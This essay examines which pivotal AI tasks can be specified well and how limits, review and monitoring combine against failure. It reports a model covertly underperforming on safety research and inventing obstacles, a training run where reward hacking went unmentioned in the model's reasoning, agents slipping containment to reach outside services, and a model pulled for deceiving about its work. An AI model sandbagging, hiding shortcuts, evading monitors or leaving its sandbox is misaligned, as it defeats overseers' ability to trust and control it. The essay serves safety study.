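The proof holds only for the modelled world. If the model leaves out the engineers who repair the power lines, a plan that endangers them can still pass verification. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. Her programme therefore also funds tools for finding hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and research on how the people affected could decide together which risks are acceptable.

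The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. It began in 2024 with the more ambitious aim of showing that AI could run real infrastructure under mathematical guarantees, and so building a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

ARIA has since changed most of the plan. It stopped choosing a team to train specialised AI for the work, according to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with David Dalrymple, then the programme's director. Frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to the proof tools. *Safeguarded AI* explains that ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to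 cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, but concluded that it was wrong.

Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who now advises the programme. In her thesis of May 2026, she says a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The £59 million programme has fully funded its tools and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple has lowered his expectations too. In Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he warns that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and advises working on ways to control and limit the harm.

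Requiring gatekeepers for any release of powerful AI might have been pivotal, because the requirement would have applied to everybody's systems. ARIA has given up on that requirement, which would have changed more than any other part of the plan, and has kept the part that people can specify best.

### Building something new

Molecular manufacturing, which builds objects molecule by molecule, would change the world far more than secure software would. People could specify many of its products well, for example by listing the position of every atom, with some tolerance. They could then check samples under a microscope.

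It is much harder to specify how the machines that make the product should behave if they leave the laboratory. Their designers could limit how many times each machine may copy itself, but a rule that it must harm no living thing it might meet would require a model of every such living thing. Similarly, Yudkowsky has said that a job like burning all GPUs would be needlessly difficult to align because the machines would have to find chips in an extremely complicated open environment.

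An order for brain emulations could state how finely to scan a brain and which equations to use for each kind of cell, but nobody yet knows how much detail matters. The operators could compare a small piece of simulated tissue with real tissue, and then compare an emulated person with the original for an hour or two. They still wouldn't know whether the emulated researchers would keep their sanity and good judgement through 27 years of isolated work.

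At 10,000 times normal speed, a problem that took a year to develop would appear in about 53 minutes. Long trials would therefore be quick, but no one could read more than a small fraction of what the fifty researchers said and wrote. A breakdown would be easy to notice, but a slow change in what the researchers cared about would be harder to detect, and no formal test for it exists. An AI might therefore build the emulation exactly to specification and still produce researchers whom nobody should trust.

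Genewein and colleagues caution that even an AI far more capable than people might not be able to upload human brains or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. A plan that depends on either technology could therefore fail even if the AI behaved well.

### An AI that only predicts

An AI might be easier to trust if it only made predictions and left people to decide what to do with them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that explain its data, and another uses those theories to give probabilities for the answers to questions. The paper suggests using it for scientific research, as a guardrail that checks what AI agents propose to do, and eventually to help develop more intelligent systems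 safely.

A prediction can affect the event it concerns, as when a forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. Armstrong and Levinstein make a similar comparison with a world where the AI stays off because a signal is blocked, but Bengio and colleagues use theirs to keep the system from gaining influence through its forecasts.

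*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a more formal case. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "this procedure is safe" learns to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI would instead record that a certain author wrote the sentence, and treat the procedure's safety as a separate claim with some probability, so it could learn from lies without learning to tell them. For example, it might explain the author's words by supposing that the procedure is safe, or that the author has shares in the company behind it.

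The training data stay fixed, and nothing that happens after the system answers can change its score. The system therefore gets no reward for steering the world, even towards outcomes that would make its predictions come true. As LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains, separate code that people can inspect would handle any searching or tool use.

Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the guardrail estimates how much doing so would raise the odds of a specified harm. Suppose the harm has a one in a million chance if the system does nothing and a one in a thousand chance if it acts. Acting then raises the odds by a factor of about 1,000, which has a natural logarithm of about 6.9. If the guardrail uses this logarithmic scale and the operators have set the limit at 2, or about a sevenfold rise, it blocks the action.

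The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The definitions of *R* and *C* group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most that training can multiply the share within any group. Suppose a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating the risk on 40 separate questions, and a random predictor from any group has an independent 50% chance of doing so on each. *R* is then 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if training could make dangerous predictors a million times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

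The safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but haven't measured them in a working system. A network's answers to 40 related questions are also unlikely to be independent, because one false belief, such as that a certain gas is harmless, could make all of them wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward coordinated errors that would serve a harmful goal, and that such errors worsen the training score.

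They also acknowledge the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge". The system has to explain its reasoning in human-readable statements that contribute to its predictions, but its network might hold beliefs that never appear in those statements. The safety case doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, misuse of the predictor, inputs designed to fool it, or agents that other developers build on top of it. The method for sorting claims from facts is so far a list of requirements rather than a finished algorithm.

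Forecasting can be specified well when people will soon observe the outcome. If a forecaster scores log(*p*) after giving probability *p* to what happened, it does best on average by reporting its true probability estimates. But the most important forecasts for a pivotal task are about possible disasters, such as whether a new machine would poison the air, and nobody wants to score those by running the machine. People have to trust that a system trained on ordinary questions remains accurate on these forecasts.

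A predictor also can't stop anyone from building another AI. It could protect people only from agents whose owners install it as a guardrail. It could help with a pivotal task by comparing plans, but picking the highest-rated of a million plans would recreate the dangers of a maximiser, even though the predictor had no goal.

*How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. The nonprofit launched with $40 million from philanthropists, which may be enough to show that the method works. But Bengio says in *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (TRT World) that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. He hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on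 the scale of the leading models.

### Asking AI to solve alignment

Another candidate is to have AI do alignment research directly, without first emulating fifty researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

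Each of these failures could be measured, so an agent could try an idea, check whether the number fell, and try again. This made success easy to specify, to the extent that the measurements captured what people cared about. But a pivotal result would be a method that keeps working on much more powerful systems, and nobody can measure that before those systems exist. Until then, researchers have to judge which ideas are promising.

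AI has been much less impressive at this. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. With so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points, so the results show no improvement but don't establish a decline. People also disagreed with the experts an estimated 23% of the time, which suggests that good research is hard to specify.

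An AI might also do worse work than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra had done this on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

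The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, sound harmful, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But the model didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

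OpenAI could measure the gap because it had graded items and a matched set of tasks to compare them with. But if someone asks an AI for a new theory of alignment, no one knows what a complete answer would contain. The AI could hold back and still give a respectable answer, and its operators might conclude that the problem was hard.

### Stopping other projects

Even a complete solution to alignment would end the danger only if everyone used it. Dewey (2015) warns in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that many projects may be unable or unwilling to invest what safety requires. If each project carries some risk, humanity's chance of survival keeps shrinking until something ends the period of risk. With ten projects a year and a 1% chance of catastrophe from each, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving one year but only about a 37% chance of surviving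 ten.

Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period:

- International coordination could restrict dangerous projects everywhere.
- A sovereign AI could take charge of preventing them.
- A project with a powerful AI at its disposal could use it to prevent them.
- Somebody could gain a decisive advantage from another technology.

A pivotal task AI belongs to the third. Dewey adds that any strategy has to work even if governments get involved, since they might take over a project, regulate it or forbid it.

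The direct version of the task is something like burning all GPUs. People could specify part of it precisely, for example that no chip above a certain performance still works on a certain date. But factories would soon make more chips, so destroying them once would only delay dangerous AI. The goal "keep anyone from building a dangerous AI" would give longer protection, but it has no natural end, so it isn't a task by Arbital's definition. A system that pursued it would have to watch the whole world indefinitely, much as a sovereign would.

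| Candidate | How fully people can state success | What is hard to state | What success would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Completely | Which theorem would matter | Almost nothing about AI risk |
| Verifying software | Very well, for each chosen property | Everything that security requires | An escaped AI could seize fewer computers |
| Running infrastructure with proofs of safety | Well, within a model | Whatever the model leaves out | Little, unless all powerful AI had to meet the same standard |
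| Molecular manufacturing | Well, for the product | Harmlessness outside the laboratory | Possibly enough to be pivotal |
| Brain emulation | Partly | Whether the emulated people keep their judgement | Possibly enough to be pivotal |
| Trusted prediction | Well, for events people can observe | Accuracy about disasters nobody can test | Other tasks would become safer |
| Alignment research | Well, for failures with a measurement | Whether a method works on stronger systems | Possibly enough to be pivotal, if everyone used the result |
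| Destroying other projects' chips | Well, for the destruction | Acceptable damage, and how to make the effect last | Pivotal, though perhaps only briefly |

None of these candidates does well on both scales, as Yudkowsky's claim predicts. A better candidate seems hard to find, because people can specify a task completely when it concerns something self-contained, such as a theorem or a short program. But the danger from later AI systems depends on what thousands of people do with computers all over the world, and anything that reliably changes what they do is hard to describe in full.

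### Does it have to be one act?

Yudkowsky's claim is about what one AI could do for one group of people. Critch accepts the claim and thinks humanity does need to change course, but he concludes that several institutions could each carry out part of the change. He calls this a "pivotal process".

His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure and includes devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If one laboratory imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. But some companies could instead design the devices and various states could install them in their own territory, changing the world piece by piece.

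Much of Critch's case concerns what happens before anyone acts. If a laboratory is known to be planning to burn everyone's GPUs, its rivals will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to carry out their own version first. The laboratory would also need staff who were willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal the AI for what they saw as the greater good. Critch argues that a shared process is safer and more practical to attempt, but doesn't predict that it will succeed.

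In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank that such plans are frightening, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder mainly because it was vaguer. Another reader pointed out that a pulse device might amount to a missile, in which case the system would fire at a foreign country whenever it mistook an ordinary computer there for one running a rogue AI.

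Readers also discussed whether such a system could be secure. One argued that engineers can already build machines that are practically impossible to hack, if the machines run only fixed code, accept very few inputs and have several processors that check each other. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI could hardly be that simple, because it would need a huge amount of information and regular updates, and both would give an attacker a way in. People can therefore verify some parts of the immune system, but not the part that decides what counts as rogue. Sharing the work among many states may make the plan more legitimate, but it doesn't make "appears to be running rogue AI" any easier to specify.

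Other critics of pivotal acts say that people seldom make complicated systems safe with one heroic intervention. A nuclear power plant, for example, is safe because it has many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing another. Defenders reply that many helpful measures together may never end the acute risk period. Both points seem right. Secure software, good forecasts and better alignment methods could each make a catastrophe less likely, but if even a small yearly risk remains, it still accumulates as in Dewey's calculation, only more slowly.

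The physicist Anthony Aguirre would do without a pivotal AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes that people refuse to build systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and instead use "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these qualities. Developers could combine several such tools into a general and powerful system, as Drexler suggested with his services, while people made the important decisions. For any remaining autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a number for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe that number. He hopes AI will help prove simple properties of complex systems, such as that a person can always shut them down.

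Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. Cures for some diseases would take longer, but almost everyone would still benefit from more powerful AI if people waited until they could build it safely. He is less sure that people could manage the tools themselves, and his answer is "a clear...maybe".

Under this plan, each AI system could have a job small enough to specify, because the pivotal step would be an agreement among people. The AI systems would help people keep the agreement, for example by making computers more secure and by proving that off switches work. Somebody would still have to specify what the agreement forbids. "No dangerous AI" is as vague as "no undesirable side effects". A limit on the computing power that developers may use is much clearer, and Aguirre wants governments to develop security features in chips to help manage it.

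But a fixed limit would soon allow more than governments intended. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needed all the permitted computing power when the agreement began would need only about 0.4% of it five years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

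## How does the answer change the need for limits and transparency?

People can only partly describe most of the tasks that might be pivotal, and training doesn't reliably make a system adopt even a well-described goal. Developers therefore want two further protections. *Limitation* restricts what a system can do, know or think about, whatever its goal. *Transparency* lets operators see what the system plans and why. How well these protections have to work depends on how likely the system is to have a wrong goal, and on whether the goal was badly described or the system failed to adopt it.

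### The arithmetic of three failures

Assume a 10% chance that the system has a wrong goal, a 10% chance that the people reviewing it miss this, and a 10% chance that its limits fail to contain the harm. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail at the same time, that happens in 10% of cases, and nine of the safeguards add no protection. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a system capable of a pivotal task, but the assumption of independence matters more than the exact figures.

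Even a partial correlation between the safeguards' failures raises the risk. Suppose that one in ten of the systems with a wrong goal is clever enough that review and limits each fail against it 55% of the time, while each fails 5% of the time against the other nine. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the correlation. But they now fail together in 3.25% of cases instead of 1%, and the total risk rises from 0.1% to about 0.33%. If both safeguards always fail on the same tenth of cases, the total risk is 1%.

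Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many techniques share weaknesses. One condition is that AI capabilities jump beyond the level at which a technique works. Another is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. A team in a hurry would probably both cut short its reviews and loosen its limits. The comparison covers ways of training and designing systems, not monitoring, so it doesn't show how closely failures of review and limits are correlated, but it suggests choosing safeguards that fail for different reasons. A third safeguard that misses half of all cases at random would halve the risk, while one that misses only a tenth would leave the risk unchanged if the others miss the same tenth.

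A better specification also reduces what review and limits have to achieve. Let *s* be the chance that the operators misstate the goal, and *a* the chance that the system doesn't adopt the goal they stated. If these are independent, the chance that the system has a wrong goal is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)

The table uses assumed failure probabilities of 1% for an easy specification or reliable adoption and 20% for a hard specification or unreliable adoption. It also uses an assumed limit of 0.1% on the total risk operators will accept.

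| Specification | Adoption | Chance of a wrong goal | Review and limits may both fail | Their main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reliable | 2% | Once in 20 cases | Insurance |
| Hard | Reliable | 21% | Once in 210 | Catching a misstated goal before the system acts on it |
| Easy | Unreliable | 21% | Once in 210 | Detecting that the system never adopted the goal |
| Hard | Unreliable | 36% | Once in 360 | Both of these jobs at once |

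If AI systems reliably adopt the goals they are given, making the goal easy to specify cuts the chance of a wrong goal from 21% to 2%, so the safeguards can fail ten times as often without raising the overall risk. If adoption is unreliable, the same improvement only cuts the chance from 36% to 21%. Better wording therefore helps most when developers can already get a system to adopt the goal they specify.

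Relatively little can go wrong when an AI's task is to prove theorems. Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs, so even a system with some other aim has to produce a valid proof to have it accepted. Limits and transparency are then a precaution against a bug in the kernel or a misstated theorem, and simple measures such as a time limit and a complete log may be enough.

When only the specification is at fault, the system tries to do what its operators wrote. If they asked for two matching objects made of strawberry tissue, it might plan to grow two lumps of leaf, and it would have no reason to hide this. Anyone who read the plan could spot the mistake, if the limits kept the system from starting until someone had read it. But the people who left fruit out of the specification may also fail to check for it in the plan, so it helps to have other people review it.

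A system that never adopted the goal is harder to detect than one given a misstated goal. If its actual goal is to get somebody to press the reward button, it might write an excellent plan for growing real strawberries because people will approve that plan. Reviewers therefore need evidence about why the system chose the plan, and the limits have to hold even if the system has a reason to get around them. The risk in the table is the same as for a misstated goal, but different safeguards would reduce it.

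### Limiting what a task AI can do

A task of limited scope may need only limited equipment and intelligence. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, sums up the approach as "don't run the search". Builders should design the system so that it never looks for ways to deceive its operators, rather than rely on its good values to reject the ones it finds.

The simplest limit is to restrict the system's power, for example by giving it one robot arm, a small budget and no connection to other computers. Builders could also limit what it knows about people, as with the behaviourist genie, which Arbital suggests might still be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology. Such a system would have difficulty manipulating anyone, since manipulation usually requires some idea of what the other person believes. But it would also be poor at guessing what its users meant or what they would object to. This limit is therefore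 most attractive when people can specify the task fully but doubt that the system has adopted it. It makes mistakes more likely when the task may be badly specified.

Limits like these are harder to build than they sound. Yudkowsky points out that a general AI doesn't have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders can't simply make one weaker than the other. He thinks people who suggest curbing an AI's ambitions by leaving out "drive" or "emotion" are not picturing the standard agent that maximises expected utility, which can seek resources without feeling anything. Builders need to understand the system's parts to know which abilities they can remove separately.

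*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth the stronger view that nobody can securely hold back an AGI in one domain without crippling it altogether. According to the essay, Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies don't share this view. Language models support the point about modules, because a single network learns chemistry, persuasion and programming together. But they don't show that these abilities can't be separated, and Drexler's services would avoid the problem by never combining them.

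Another obstacle is that more power helps with almost any goal. A strawberry system could do its job better with faster software, a second microscope or a larger supply of chemicals. Each may be harmless, but the pressure to get them would appear in many parts of the system's work. Yudkowsky expects that builders would have to counter it in all of them. A single rule against "seeking power" would leave the system to decide whether a microscope counts.

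Limits also have to be specified. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that shared safety standards cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and that society decide where to set the cap. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they argued that humans could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If so, some limits are worth having even when the goal is well specified and the AI has adopted it.

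A cap on a model's ability is hard to express as a number. OpenAI favours measuring ability with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one could solve much harder problems when given time to reason. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

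### A machine in a sealed cube

Bensinger suggested another kind of limit to Wentworth, in which the system attends only to a few cubic feet of space, or only to structures smaller than 10 micrometres. This would remove the need to define impact, and Bensinger hoped it would also mean the system didn't have to model people.

Wentworth objected to the waste heat, which he expected to be at least as much as a nuclear weapon releases. Even a slow release could be a problem. A machine running at 50 megawatts gives off about as much heat in a day as a kiloton of TNT, and one that considered only the cube would ignore the heat's effects outside it.

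Bensinger's proposal depended on three conditions:

- The system is only slightly superhuman. It does a vast amount of reasoning at the level of an ordinary Google engineer, with rare, short and controlled bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann.
- It cares about thinking only about the cube.
- It wants to build the particular machine its operators need.

If the operators were rightly confident of all three, he thought they could plausibly save the world and would be unlikely to destroy it if they failed. Sealing the cube and putting it somewhere remote would add a margin of safety.

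The last condition still requires specification and adoption, so the cube doesn't replace them. But it might make other protections easier. A system that acts on the wider world could improve itself or build a smarter successor, so it is hard to guarantee how intelligent it will remain. If it is willing to modify itself, its goal is harder to guarantee too. Operators would also find it easier to shut down a system that wasn't thinking about them or about itself. Bensinger considered a system that cares only about the cube but thinks about the world outside it to be "vastly scarier" than one that never thinks about that world.

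The heat is an ordinary engineering problem that people could anticipate. A more serious weakness is that the guarantees about intelligence, goals and shutdown all depend on the attention limit. If it fails, all three weaken, so they can't count as independent safeguards. Bensinger also knew of no line of research that would produce such a limit, since it requires controlling a system's thoughts and not just its outputs. The sealed-room agent of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter avoids this difficulty by removing the reward for influencing the outside world, but the agent is still free to think about that world.

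Bensinger had a hunch that being able to limit attention in this way would get people at least 80% of the way to saving the world, but he hoped nobody would have to rely on that hunch.

### Reviewing a plan before anyone acts on it

The most direct form of transparency is to make the system write out its plan and wait for approval. For the strawberry task, reviewers would check each procedure, its materials and its likely by-products. This works best if the plan is short and written to help reviewers understand it.

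A plan for brain emulation would be long, and experiments would keep changing it during review. If the plan had 10,000 steps and a person needed five minutes to check each one, a full review would take about 21 working weeks. Checking steps one by one can also miss a danger that comes from their combination.

Other AI systems could help. Dung and Mai describe *debate*, a method in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. One system might argue that a procedure for building a cell is safe, while the other looks for faults. The person then has to judge only the points the systems disagree on. The method relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. Theorists have proved that, under idealised assumptions, it favours the truth even when the debaters are much cleverer than the judge. But two copies of one model may overlook the same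 fault, and then the debate adds little to an ordinary review.

People need to understand an AI's plan even if they carry it out themselves. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* points out that people who do the physical work for an AI are, from its point of view, its hands. The AI could lead them to do things they would reject on reflection. A technician who mixes two chemicals because the instructions call for it adds no protection unless somebody knows what the mixture does.

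### Reading out what a model knows

Researchers could instead try to extract a model's knowledge and do the planning themselves. They would look inside the model for what it had learned about cells, and the model would never propose an action. This approach is most attractive when people doubt that the model has adopted the goal it was given, because the model could not choose what to tell them.

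Dung and Mai describe two methods that partly achieve this. In *representation engineering*, researchers show a model examples of a concept, such as honesty, and record the activity inside the network. They then look for a direction in that activity that tracks the concept, which they can monitor or alter. *Sparse autoencoders* give a more detailed picture by separating the activity into many concepts, but researchers still have trouble scaling them up and evaluating the results. Either method may fail if the behaviour that matters doesn't correspond to a stable pattern in the network.

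Being able to find a concept in a network also doesn't mean researchers can find a procedure there. A network may well store what biologists already know about cell membranes. But nobody knows how to assemble a strawberry cell by cell, so the answer can't be in the training data, and a system would have to work it out. That brings back the directed reasoning that Bensinger considers dangerous. He notes that a system can steer towards outcomes even if its only output is what programmers extract from its network with such tools. Researchers who read the network directly still depend on what the system chooses to think about, even though they no longer depend on how it words its answers.

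Transparency might be easier to design in than to add later. Arbital lists "known-algorithm AIs" as one kind of task AI. These would modify themselves little or not at all, so their builders would mostly know how they worked and could count on that not changing. Today's leading models don't fit this description, because their developers know the training procedure but not most of what the network has learned.

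### When training changes the evidence

For now, developers get much of their evidence from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A model that is about to take a shortcut often writes this down. Developers may be tempted to penalise such remarks during training, and Google found out by accident what can happen when they are penalised.

In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on that model:

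| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. The number it did mention would have fallen, so someone who monitored only what the model wrote would have concluded that it was improving.

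In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, Google found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger runs.

The finding undermines the assumption that a wrong goal and a failed review are independent. If developers train a system to avoid the misbehaviour their reviewers detect, training favours misbehaviour the reviewers miss. A review that at first catches nine out of ten problems might later catch far fewer, even if nobody changes it.

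Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors to keep the written reasoning useful, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines similarly recommend that automatic graders not see a model's reasoning. This removes the direct training pressure on the reasoning, but a model may still be able to control what it writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

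Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. When it has a motive to defeat monitoring of that reasoning, it often can, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This is mildly encouraging for a pivotal task, which would be hard enough that the system would need to reason in writing. This advantage for monitoring would disappear if later models could do more of the work without writing anything down.

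### How OpenAI combines its safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company divides the work between limits, monitoring and alignment. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once staff or customers use the model with wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and the controls around it. As in the four cases, limits matter most while adoption is in doubt.

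In July, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment got past security restrictions and gained unauthorised access to the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI learned from this that containment alone wasn't enough. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, runs them with restricted privileges on isolated virtual machines, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test whether the containment holds.

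NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes several layers of monitoring. Simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI further checks a random 5% of what they don't flag. An AI reviewer reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines anything the reviewer flags. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, are sensitive enough that they skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

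Detecting a problem helps only if somebody then stops the system. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring caught this and a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until staff shut it down. The single figure for review in the arithmetic above combines several such steps, all of which have to work. If detection, acknowledgement and shutdown each succeed 95% of the time, the process as a whole fails about 14% of the time.

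OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and later announced a central system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identity number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. When somebody orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops. The design doesn't rely on the job's own code to obey the order, and it is a sensible answer to what went wrong in September. But it can't undo what the model has already done, so it would be little help once a model was copying itself outside the laboratory.

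Each research job that uses AI agents must also have an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases too, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge at each level.

Evidence about adoption is the weakest part of such an argument. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it can't test a model in every situation, so it combines fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. One of its studies found, surprisingly, that models that often think about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even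 though they didn't accurately predict how often each one would misbehave.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its task without asking, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI lost little by cancelling because it could wait for a better model. The makers of a pivotal tool might have to choose between using a system they have doubts about and letting a rival go first.

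Several of OpenAI's layers use AI models to monitor other AI models, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. If the monitors resemble the models they monitor, they may share their blind spots. The layers would then fail together more often than their separate results suggest.

### When neither the goal nor its adoption is sound

OpenAI's approach is to give a model more access as confidence in it grows. This is a problem for a pivotal task, because the results must eventually leave the sandbox as a design people build, a program they run or advice they follow. Limits can delay this and give reviewers more time, but they don't show whether a design is good or disastrous.

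If people can't state the goal well and the system may be pursuing another one, the reviewers have very little to go on. They have no complete statement to compare the design with, and they can't count on the system to explain it honestly. A design for emulating brains might meet every requirement they had thought of. Suppose they could do no better than chance and approved half of the bad designs. With the table's 36% chance of a wrong goal, and no effective limits once people had built the design, the risk would be

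0.36 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.18, or 18%

That is 180 times the 0.1% the operators were willing to accept, though it would still meet Yudkowsky's much looser standard in *AGI Ruin*, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If a wrong goal is nearly certain, as a more pessimistic view holds, the same review would leave the risk at about 50%. Both figures may be too high, because not every wrong goal would lead to a disaster on that scale.

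Adding more reviewers with the same knowledge wouldn't help much, because they would tend to approve the same bad designs. Splitting the work into pieces that people can check would help more, since each piece would be more like proving a theorem than governing the world. Limits could restrict the system to those pieces, but someone would still have to judge the combined result.

No known combination of limits and review makes it safe to run a system capable of a pivotal task when operators doubt both that its goal is safely specified and that it has adopted that goal. Such a combination could still exist. For example, a method for reading a system's goals directly would let operators detect when it hasn't adopted the goal it was given. Until they have such a method, the dependable limit is to keep the system too weak to do the task.
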